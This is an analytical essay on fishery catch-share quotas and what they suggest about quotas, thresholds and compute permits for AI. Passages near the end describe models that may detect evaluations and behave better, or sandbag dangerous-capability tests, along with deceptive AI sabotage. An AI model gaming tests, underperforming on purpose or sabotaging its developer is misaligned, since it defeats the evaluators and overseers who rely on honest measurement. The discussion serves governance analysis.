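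The model assumes that anyone can enter. In British Columbia, however, licences capped the fleet at 435 boats, so owners competed for fish in large part by spending more on each boat.

An individual quota removes the reward for speed. An owner with 20 tonnes of quota cannot land more by buying a faster boat, so they can wait for good weather or better prices. If quotas are transferable, an owner who sells their quota saves the yearly cost of a boat, and the buyer spreads the cost of one boat over more fish.

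### Longer seasons and smaller fleets

Halibut is an extreme case. *Slowing the race to fish*, by Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), reports a much broader test. They matched 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with similar fisheries that did not, then compared how the timing of the catch changed in each pair. Birkenbach's *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"* reports that, with catch shares, boats took about one month longer on average to land 80 per cent of the year's catch.

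In a few fisheries, the catch became more concentrated in time. These tended to be fisheries for cheaper species in places where boats caught several kinds of fish. Owners may have caught the cheaper species quickly to leave more time for valuable ones.

EDF's *Sharing the catch means more for everyone* cites a much larger effect, an increase in the average season from 63 to 245 days. But a season can stay open for months after boats have landed most of their fish. The one-month estimate is more informative because it is based on when boats landed their catch and compares fisheries that had catch shares with fisheries that didn't.

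Squires, Jeon and colleagues studied fleet capacity in *Controlling excess capacity in common-pool resource industries*, using 107 records from British Columbia halibut boats. The records cover 1988, before quotas; 1991, when quotas began; and 1994, after they had become transferable.

| Average for the boats sampled | 1988 | 1991 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew, including the captain | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
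| Halibut landed per week of fishing (pounds) | 17,541 | 7,199 | 8,654 |
| Price per pound (1994 Canadian dollars) | 2.03 | 3.08 | 3.85 |

The boats fished more slowly and received much better prices. Spreading landings over the year lets owners sell more fish fresh, instead of selling it all at once to buyers who have to freeze it. But the fleet's total catch was 44 per cent lower in 1991 than in 1988, so scarcity could also have raised the price. The researchers sampled different boats each year, and only 19 in 1994. They conclude, fairly cautiously, that individual quotas could reduce overcapacity.

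The smallest fleet that could take the catch is the total limit divided by the catch per boat per day times the number of days. By this formula, a season of 245 days needs only about a fortieth as many boats as a season of 6 days. But the actual fleet shrank by about a third between 1990 and 1996. Limits on how much quota one boat could hold slowed consolidation, and owners who earned most of their income from other species had less reason to leave.

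### Did quotas save fish?

The best-known evidence comes from *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008), which compiled records of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, including 121 that had adopted individual quotas. The paper counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10 per cent of its highest recorded catch up to then. By this definition, about 27 per cent of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003, and collapse was about half as common among those with quotas.

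Quota fisheries might have been healthier from the start or located in better-run parts of the world, so the researchers matched them with other fisheries from similar ecosystems or of similar species. They had first estimated that quotas reduced the probability of collapse by 13.7 percentage points. With matching, the reduction was about 7 points, plus roughly half a point for each further year under quotas. That yearly gain was about equal to the rate at which other fisheries were getting worse. They calculate that if every fishery had switched to quotas in 1970 and gained as much, only 9 per cent would have been in collapse by 2003.

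*Tragedy, property rights, and the commons* (Isaksen and Richter, 2018) found that fisheries that later adopted quotas were already on a different trend from those that did not. A simple comparison would therefore attribute to quotas some changes that would have happened anyway. Isaksen and Richter controlled for other changes over time and used a country's quota systems in areas such as forests, water and pollution to predict whether it would adopt fishing quotas. This was meant to isolate adoption that reflected a government's general preference for quotas rather than the condition of its fish.

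Isaksen and Richter still found that quotas made collapse about 7 to 8 per cent less likely on average, although the effect took about a decade to appear. This makes it harder to dismiss the earlier result as selection. But governments that use quotas for forests and pollution may also be better at enforcing environmental rules, so some of the estimated benefit could come from enforcement rather than from fishing quotas. When Isaksen and Richter used measurements of fish stocks instead of catches, they had data on far fewer fisheries, and the result was not statistically significant.

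Another problem with measuring collapse by catches is that recorded catches can rise simply because reporting improves. Nowlis and van Benthem (2012), in *Do Property Rights Lead to Sustainable Catch Increases?*, examined a finding that catches had tripled, on average, in the two decades after fisheries adopted quotas, following an initial drop of only about 20 per cent. In standard models of fish growth, catches could rise that much only if stocks had been badly depleted, which did not fit the data. Nowlis and van Benthem suggest that governments often improved catch reporting when they introduced quotas, so boats recorded fish they had previously hidden. Better reporting could explain the whole tripling only if boats had been reporting just a third of their catch, so it is probably only part of the explanation.

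Nowlis and van Benthem also object to the comparison group used by Costello and colleagues, which included fisheries with no catch limit. A quota fishery has both a total limit and individual shares, so comparing it with one that has neither cannot show whether the limit or the shares helped.

Melnychuk and colleagues (2012) made a more useful comparison, which separates them. They examined 345 stocks in 11 regions and checked whether fleets were taking a larger share of each stock than managers intended. Conservation Evidence's *Introduce catch shares* summarises the results:

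| Type of control | Stocks fished too heavily |
|---|---|
| Catch shares, full or partial | 9–17% |
| Total catch limit without individual shares | 13% |
| Effort controls, such as days at sea or size limits | 41% |

Having a total catch limit was associated with much less frequent overfishing, while dividing the catch made little difference. Governments did not assign these rules at random, and those that limited effort may have had poorer data or weaker enforcement. Stock sizes relative to their targets also did not differ significantly between the groups. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that most of the conservation benefit comes from the total limit.

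Individual shares may help indirectly. A healthy stock makes a share more valuable, so owners have a reason to support cautious limits and report cheats. Isaksen and Richter cite a study which found that quotas helped overexploited stocks but had no effect on healthy ones. The incentive is weaker for fishers who lease their quota, because they do not own the asset that gains value.

### Who lost access

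Governments usually gave the first quotas away, mostly to boat owners with a record of large catches. In British Columbia, the formula combined the boat's best recent halibut catch with its size. For surf clams off the American east coast, 80 per cent of an owner's quota depended on past catches and 20 per cent on the boat's length × width × depth. Such formulas reward owners who overinvested during the race to fish. Crew members generally received nothing, although they had helped to make the catches.

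In an April 2026 reassessment of American programmes, Spiegel and colleagues argue that trading then pushed out many smaller operators. In 2010, most boats in the New England groundfish fishery, which includes cod, haddock and flounder, could move from limits on days at sea to group catch shares. The number of boats making trips fell by 37 per cent over the next five years, and boats between 30 and 50 feet long declined most. The number had already fallen by 14 per cent in the three years before the change, so catch shares did not cause all of the decline.

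One investor-owned company, Blue Harvest, bought 12 boats and 27 permits in 2020 and controlled 12 per cent of the permitted groundfish catch by 2022. It went bankrupt the following year, owing money to more than 2,200 creditors.

Quotas save money by shrinking the fleet, so when boats and crews leave, economists can see a gain where fishing communities see a loss. The market does not ensure that people who lose their work share in the savings. *Taking Stock of Catch Shares* notes that evidence about fairness, jobs and consolidation has been largely anecdotal on both sides. Rules can soften the effects. Spiegel and colleagues profiled four programmes and judged that Alaska's, for halibut and sablefish, did the most to keep fishing communities involved.

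They largely agree with the earlier comparisons that the total limit matters more for conservation than how managers divide it. They cite an average fall of 31 per cent in discarded bycatch (unwanted species) within five years of adopting catch shares, but little change in the size of fish populations.

### What a quota needs

Individual quotas worked for halibut partly because several conditions were already in place or governments could create them:

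- Scientists could estimate the stock, which is easier for a long-lived fish such as halibut.
- Governments could keep outsiders away. In the 1970s most coastal countries began claiming control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of shore. Without that power, foreign boats could have taken the fish that quota owners left behind.
- Officials could weigh the catch. Halibut are large and valuable, and boats bring them to a limited number of ports.
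- Each quota had an identified holder, so officials could subtract every landing from someone's account.
- Officials could monitor boats and punish violations. If an illegal tonne brings $2,000 in profit and officials detect one in ten, the fine has to exceed $20,000 a tonne to make cheating unprofitable.

Many fisheries lack at least one of these. Isaksen and Richter found that quotas were more effective where countries strongly protected ownership and where fish were valuable and grew quickly. Fast-growing species are common in tropical waters, but many tropical countries have weaker legal institutions, and few fisheries had both advantages.

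### Discards and false reports

Only fish brought to port count against a quota, which gives crews a reason to throw some back. An owner with 20 tonnes of quota earns most by filling it with the most valuable fish and discarding the rest, many of which die. In a mixed fishery, a crew that has used up its cod quota but still has haddock quota may keep fishing and dump the cod.

Crews can also report one species as another. Carlos Rafael, who owned one of New England's largest groundfish fleets, pleaded guilty in 2017 to reporting cod and other tightly limited species as haddock, for which he had plenty of quota. Regulators normally check a captain's report against the buyer's, but this does little good when the same person controls both, and Rafael also owned the company that bought the fish.

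An accurately enforced catch limit still fails if it is too high. Ministers in the European Union have often set limits above the scientific advice, and that advice has often been too optimistic. Off Newfoundland, the large offshore companies already held individual shares of the northern cod catch in the 1980s, but scientists had overestimated the stock. It collapsed, and Canada closed the fishery in 1992. A later study, summarised by Conservation Evidence, found that 68 per cent of stocks under catch shares had fishing rates below their targets or within 10 per cent of them. For the other third, fishing rates were more than 10 per cent above target.

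### The observer effect

Regulators estimate discards by placing observers on some fishing trips and applying what they see to the rest. This works only if crews fish the same way when no observer is aboard.

Chad Demarest, an economist with the US National Marine Fisheries Service, compared trips that the same New England groundfish boats made with and without an observer. Observed trips were generally shorter and brought back less fish, probably because captains with an observer aboard avoided areas where they might catch cod or other species for which they had little quota. Without an observer, they could fish there and discard the excess unseen.

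The resulting error can be large. Suppose observers join 20 per cent of trips and see crews discard 5 per cent of the cod they catch, while crews on the other trips discard 30 per cent. If every trip catches the same amount of cod, crews discard 25 per cent overall, but the official estimate is 5 per cent. Scientists then underestimate how many cod the fleet kills, which can distort the next catch limit.

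Adding a few more observers makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias, because captains still know which trips are observed. (Some AI models likewise behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.) Choosing trips at random doesn't help either if captains learn before sailing whether theirs was chosen. To remove the bias, regulators have to watch every trip, or record every trip on camera and keep secret which recordings they will review. British Columbia has required cameras or observers on all its groundfish trips since 2006. New England's regulators approved a similar target for observers in 2022, but made it depend on federal funding.

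### Why input controls last

Many fisheries still rely on input controls even though quotas can save so much money, partly because quotas are expensive to monitor. Boyce argues that input controls also persist because suppliers profit from wasteful fishing.

In Boyce's model, a regulator weighs the interests of boat captains, consumers and suppliers of inputs such as vessels and gear. A short, frantic season requires a lot of equipment. In the earlier example, keeping 500 boats costs their owners $20 million a year, and keeping 50 would cost $2 million. The smaller fleet would save owners $18 million, but boatyards and equipment makers would lose that much in sales. Their profits would fall by less than $18 million, so society as a whole would gain, but these suppliers would still have a strong reason to oppose the change.

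Boyce shows that a regulator would choose rules that eliminate the fishery's profit only if it cared far more about suppliers than about captains. Licence limits are a compromise, since they give captains some profit while costing suppliers less than quotas would. In an extreme case of inefficient rules, regulators banned motors and winches in Alaska's Bristol Bay salmon fishery for some years after the Second World War, so crews had to fish under sail and haul their nets by hand.

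The theory explains who might resist quotas, but it is hard to test. Boyce infers how much regulators care about suppliers from the rules they choose, which are also what the theory is meant to explain. The model also leaves out enforcement costs. A regulator who did not care about boatyards might still limit the number of boats because nobody could reliably weigh the catch.

When the Pacific halibut fishery moved to quotas, regulators kept some of the old input rules, which Boyce interprets as an attempt to limit suppliers' losses. British Columbia, for instance, still restricts gear and boat length. But in Boyce's model, mild restrictions on a quota fishery hurt suppliers and help captains by making inputs cheaper, so the interpretation holds only if the halibut restrictions were severe.

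Most quota fisheries keep some input rules, and there are good biological reasons for them. A limit in tonnes does not control where boats fish, how old the fish they catch are or what else their gear kills. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives* reports that almost all of British Columbia's groundfish stocks were entirely under individual transferable quotas, but that regulators had also permanently closed some fishing grounds, typically 10 to 20 per cent of each stock's area.

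## What an AI quota could count

A halibut quota works because officials can weigh each landing and subtract it from the quota holder's account. An AI quota would also need something to measure. The plausible candidates are what a model can do, how much risk experts think it poses, how much people use it, and how much harm it has done.

| What the quota would count | Who could measure it | When | How accurately | Could anyone undo a breach? |
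|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | The developer or an outside tester | During and after training | Success proves an ability, but failure does not rule it out | Yes, until someone publishes or steals the model |
| Estimated risk | The developer, with outside review | Before release, then every few months | Poorly for rare disasters | Partly, by restoring safeguards or withdrawing access |
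| Amount of use | The developer or cloud provider | Continuously | Well for hosted models, badly for private copies | Providers can stop further use but cannot take back answers |
| Realised harm | Victims, courts, investigators and developers | Afterwards | Depends on who looks for it | Often not |

### How a model differs from a tonne of fish

Unlike a halibut, which can be landed only once, a trained model is a file that anyone who holds it can easily copy. A national quota of three dangerous models would make little sense, because one of them could soon be running in thousands of places.

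A fishery's catch also adds up over the season, so officials can see the limit approaching and stop the fishing. A model's abilities become known only when someone tests it, after it already exists. Developers can test partly trained versions, and a model halfway through its run is only one doubling of compute short of the finished one. Since performance tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, these tests give some warning of gradual gains, but they may give none of sudden ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists abrupt changes with scale among the limitations of its August assessment.

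A single breach can also matter more than any total. If a fleet with a limit of 20,000 tonnes lands 5 per cent too much, the regulator can deduct the extra 1,000 tonnes from next year's limit. But if testers examine 20 dangerous models and have an independent 95 per cent chance of recognising each one, they have only a 36 per cent chance of recognising all 20. For catastrophic abilities, a regulator would therefore need a ceiling on every model. Such ceilings would leave no shared total to divide or trade, so they would lack much of what made individual quotas useful in fisheries.

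### Measured capability

Training produces capability, so capability is the most natural counterpart of the catch. But a model that fails a dangerous task may still succeed if a user gives it better instructions, better software tools or more inference compute.

The stage at which regulators measure also matters. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had built a model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Regulators who tested models only on release, much as officials weigh fish at the dock, would not have counted it. But a company can use an unreleased model for its own research, and thieves can try to steal it.

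A developer can lock away or delete its own copy of a model that turns out to be too capable, but not the copies that other people hold. Ansari notes that further training can remove safeguards built into the model.

### Estimated risk

Risk depends on safeguards and users as well as ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A capability limit would treat the two alike, but a risk limit could allow one and forbid the other.

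Risk is closer to what a regulator cares about, but it is harder to measure. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as "very low". METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report with access to some non-public material. Its original review found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion, but did not find that the risk was high.

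The February estimate also relied on safeguards that were partly switched off, which an outsider would have had little chance of noticing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters had been missing for eleven months. Anthropic revised its February verdict when it disclosed this in August.

A true risk quota would also need risk estimates that regulators could add up. Suppose a country accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year and divided it equally among ten developers, at 1 in 10,000 each. A developer's track record could not confirm that it had met its limit, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly chance was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a disaster.

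*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a simpler score, modelled on the risk-weighted assets that bank regulators use. It scales a model's effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for its reach into other systems. If the factors multiply, a model with 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2 scores 10²⁵. However, autonomy is measured against the most autonomous system in the industry, so an unchanged model's score falls when a rival builds an even more autonomous one. The score may help compare developers, but a cap on it could not keep total danger below a fixed level.

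### Amount of use

Of the things an AI quota could count, use is the most like tonnage. Providers already meter it for billing, can link most of it to a customer, and can cut that customer off. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that an average answer from a model with half a trillion parameters takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. At the paper's figure of 2.5 billion prompts a day, OpenAI would need about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year to answer its users.

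But the total matters very little for the most serious dangers. A quota that halved those prompts would still leave 1.25 billion a day, and someone seeking help with a weapon might need only a few hundred. A quota on use is better suited to harms that grow with the total, such as electricity consumption.

Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that major providers already used the underlying technology for fifteen of them commercially. None was adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself, and the ratings do not cover models on people's own computers. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run.

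### Realised harm

Counting actual harm avoids the need to predict it, but the count depends on how carefully people look for it. WDBO reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's researchers had found spyware vendors, state-sponsored propagandists and others misusing its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Some users had also attempted research that could have led to biological weapons. A company that searched less carefully would have less misuse to report and would look safer under a harm quota, much as a fishery with poor records can appear to have small catches.

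Fines and compensation can work for frequent, limited harms such as fraud, but they are a weak deterrent to a catastrophe that costs far more than the company responsible is worth, because the company cannot pay more than it has.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

The nearest existing rules on output are the capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks. Anthropic calls its version "if-then" commitments, under which the company introduces stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also have capability thresholds, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

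Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has four thresholds for ability or use:

- **Known chemical or biological weapons.** The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them. Anthropic responds with filters, access controls and security measures.
- **Novel chemical or biological weapons.** The model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic extends its protections to a wider range of uses.
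- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** A system with extensive access and some ability to deceive could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic reports on such systems' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them.
- **Automated research.** The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic plans its strictest measures here, including logs of all critical development work.

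If progress normally multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, doubling the pace means multiplying it by 81, because two years of progress would happen in one.

A catch limit stops fishing once it is reached, but a developer that crosses one of these thresholds can keep training and selling models if it adds the safeguards. The legal compute thresholds are similar in that they also trigger duties.

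Anthropic's framework is voluntary too. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping its models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment because, if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and commits to following those recommendations only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Halibut captains had a similar problem before individual quotas, because a captain who held back left more fish for the others.

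California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, as New York's RAISE Act soon will. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for the California law and the EU's code of practice. Outsiders can check a developer's conduct against its published framework, but developers still largely choose their own thresholds.

Developers can also change their own thresholds, whereas fishing companies normally cannot redefine their catch limits. On May 26, 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons, saying the new version better matched the threat it was concerned about, and the next month it published its verdict on Mythos 5. The revision may well have been an improvement.

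### The 2026 biology decisions

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed the threshold for known weapons. It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reached the same two verdicts and acknowledged some uncertainty. The company concluded that the model could not replace rare experts because it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only a specialist was likely to catch. Anthropic still applied the expanded biology safeguards it had used for Mythos 5.

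Anthropic therefore applied different burdens of proof to the two thresholds. It could not say with full confidence that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the lower one, but treated it as crossed to be cautious. It was similarly uncertain about the higher one, but judged it "not crossed". The extra safeguards make this difference matter less in practice, but they also mean that the company chose which protections to use by its own judgement rather than by the threshold.

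Both verdicts relied heavily on a few people's opinions. Two chemistry experts thought Mythos 5.1 was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. More experts would help, but evaluators can't safely test the ability itself, because that would mean making a weapon. They have to infer it from partial tasks, and one apparent weakness can be enough for them to conclude that a model falls short.

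In another test, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range associated with Anthropic's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people and seemed too easy to reveal differences between capable models. Those objections are reasonable, but Anthropic was judging a test of its own model.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic's November decision that the next model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold either. But he calls such judgements "a function of vibes" and asks what score would have led to the opposite verdict. He also doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. His criticism is more persuasive because he agrees with the result and objects to how Anthropic decides.

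He does reject Anthropic's verdict on automated research, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside the company by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress in capabilities, which may not be quite the same quantity. But if the two are close, the estimate's range includes values on both sides of the threshold, so it cannot establish whether the company has crossed it.

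### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often write during evaluations that they may be in a test. If a model behaves better when it identifies a possible test, the results will overstate how safely it behaves in ordinary use. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's scaling policy acknowledges that AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing", and its August risk report mentions that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

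New England's groundfish captains likewise fished differently with an observer aboard. But captains know when an observer is present and have an obvious financial reason to act differently. A model's output may mention a suspected test, but that suspicion is a guess, and mentioning it does not prove that the model's behaviour changed. The groundfish comparison is therefore useful for identifying how the measurements could go wrong, but not for estimating the size of the error.

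The AI equivalent of putting cameras on every fishing trip would be to monitor everything a hosted model does for real users. That monitoring would begin only after release, when even one dangerous answer might do unacceptable harm.

### Permits weighted by assessed risk

Two recent proposals would create tradable permits for compute, for very different purposes. In February 2026 Joel Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposed a cap on the total compute for high-stakes training runs. Developers would buy permits, and independent evaluations would set a multiplier for each developer:

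permits needed = risk multiplier × compute

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need permits for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a multiplier of 0.5, but for 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with a multiplier of 2. Better safeguards would lower the multiplier and so save the developer money on permits.

Christoph compares metering compute with measuring carbon emissions at a smokestack. Both can be measured in a common unit, but compute's relation to the harm is more like that of fishing boats. Carbon dioxide warms the climate whichever factory releases it, so a steelmaker that switches to a cleaner furnace does what the regulator wants. A developer that switches to a better algorithm, however, uses less compute but can still produce an equally dangerous model.

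Christoph says emissions under the EU's carbon market, which began in 2005, have fallen by roughly 47 per cent. If a compute cap fell by that much in a single year while algorithms became three times as efficient, effective compute would still rise by 59 per cent. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and wants permits to be only one layer of regulation, alongside evaluations and incident reports.

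The risk multiplier partly corrects for this, because a more dangerous developer would need more permits for the same compute. But to set the multiplier, evaluators would have to make the kind of subjective judgements about capability that Christoph wants to avoid by regulating compute. They would also have to set it before training, when they could assess the developer's safeguards but not the new model. Setting a provisional multiplier and correcting it later might help, but the correction would not remove a dangerous model that already existed.

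Discounts would also loosen the cap. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, permits for 10²⁷ FLOP would allow 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training. That might be acceptable if the safeguards halved the danger of each FLOP, but not if developers had mainly learned to satisfy the evaluators. The permits would still need a separate limit on each run, as other tradable compute allowances do.

### Permits meant to encourage substitution

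Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce the energy that AI uses and give smaller companies a source of income. Their proposal covers only inference for consumers and exempts training. A regulator would give each company free allowances of power, calculated as

A = O × B × C

where O is the number of FLOP the company uses, B is a benchmark for watts per FLOP, and C is an adjustment that is normally 1. If the company's own consumption is E watts per FLOP, its allowance covers A/E FLOP. A company that uses 20 per cent less power per FLOP than the benchmark needs only 80 per cent of its allowance and can sell the rest. One that uses 25 per cent more can cover only 80 per cent of its FLOP and has to buy allowances or cut back.

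In their model, a company gains from the quality of its answers but pays for each FLOP. It chooses the amount of compute x that maximises

−x^(−k) − a × x

where k describes how quickly errors fall as compute rises and a is the cost per FLOP. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If each FLOP also uses up an allowance worth b, the best choice falls to (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and a and b both equal to 0.01, compute falls from 10 units to 7.1.

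The proof treats the company's allowance as fixed, but under the allocation rule it grows with the FLOP the company uses. If regulators based the allowance on recent use, a company that expanded this year would get more allowances later, which would offset part of the cost. A stricter benchmark would not necessarily reduce the total either, because a company that exactly met it would receive enough for all its current FLOP, however low the benchmark went. The scheme would probably make computing more efficient, but it might not cap the amount of computing or even the energy used.

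The purpose of this proposal is to encourage substitution. A company saves energy if it replaces FLOP with a better algorithm, or old chips with more efficient ones. A developer that responded to a safety cap in the same way would undermine the cap.

### When substitution defeats a limit

Suppose a fishery limits the number of lobster trap lines because whales get tangled in them. The rule still works if fishers learn to catch more lobsters per line, because the number of lines in the water does not increase. But if the limit is meant to protect the lobsters, better traps defeat it.

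Substitution generally defeats an input limit only when the harm comes from the output. When the input itself causes the harm, replacing it with something harmless serves the regulator's purpose, but the limit has to cover every input that causes the harm. Under Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, a company could move work from inference to training by training a larger model that needs less computation per answer. Training also uses electricity, so the total saving could be small.

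A cap on compute could therefore save electricity but fail to limit dangerous capabilities. Advocates need to say which goal they want it to serve, because evidence that it achieves one is weak evidence that it achieves the other.

### Compute decides whom to test, capability decides what is allowed

Several writers conclude that regulators should use compute first and capability second, because compute is known earlier but capability is the better guide to danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute to detect models that deserve scrutiny, then using evaluations to decide what safeguards they need. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, also treats compute mainly as a trigger for scrutiny. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly says that compute thresholds, if regulators use them at all, may work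 best as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply.

A developer planning a large training run would notify the regulator before starting. Testers would examine the model during and after training, and the results would determine whether the developer could use it internally, sell it or publish it. Belfield points out that only a few companies can train frontier models, and only once or twice a year, so the burden would be small.

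Using a compute threshold to trigger tests, rather than to forbid a run, reduces the damage from substitution. If a developer reached the threshold and also found a better algorithm, the tests could still detect the extra capability. Developers also have less reason to avoid this kind of threshold.

But better algorithms would weaken the filter, just as they would weaken a cap, by letting developers train equally capable models with less compute. Belfield expects the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to rise over time so that it covers only a small number of frontier systems. This would keep the regulator's attention on the leading developers. However, the threshold would have to fall to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, and the number of models to test could become very large.

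Regulators could also test a random sample of models below the threshold. If 50 such models all proved harmless, regulators could be fairly confident that no more than about 6 per cent were dangerous. That would still allow for 60 dangerous models in every 1,000, so the sample would show whether the threshold was failing badly but could not prove it safe.

Frazier and Reddie (2025) object in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* that harm depends on how people use a model. They argue that inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90 miles per hour are more dangerous than careful drivers of large pickup trucks at 10. Likewise, a small model that gives bad medical advice can do more harm than a large one in a research laboratory. This is a strong argument against relying on compute to limit everyday harms, which existing rules on medicine or lending may handle better.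 The argument is weaker for models that could help create a weapon, because the developer cannot choose every user's purpose. Frazier and Reddie also accept compute as a possible trigger for closer scrutiny.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a different problem in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and their abilities also depend on how much compute they use when running, so testing one model alone could miss what the whole system can do. Testers can give the model tools and a large inference budget, and repeat the tests when these improve, but they cannot try every combination that users might build. This is one reason to place some duties on companies as well.

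Someone other than the developer would also need to judge the test results. Anthropic's own policy says that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. Regulators could require a developer to show that a model was below a threshold, instead of waiting for proof that the model had crossed it. That would make them less likely to miss a dangerous model, but would also restrict some harmless ones.

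Even a good test comes too late if a model is dangerous as soon as it exists, for instance because it could sabotage its developer's work or because thieves could steal it before testing ends. The combined approach therefore depends on the developer being able to contain a model long enough to test it. Doubt that developers can do this is a reason to prefer a hard cap on training, since compute is one of the few things a regulator can limit before the model exists.
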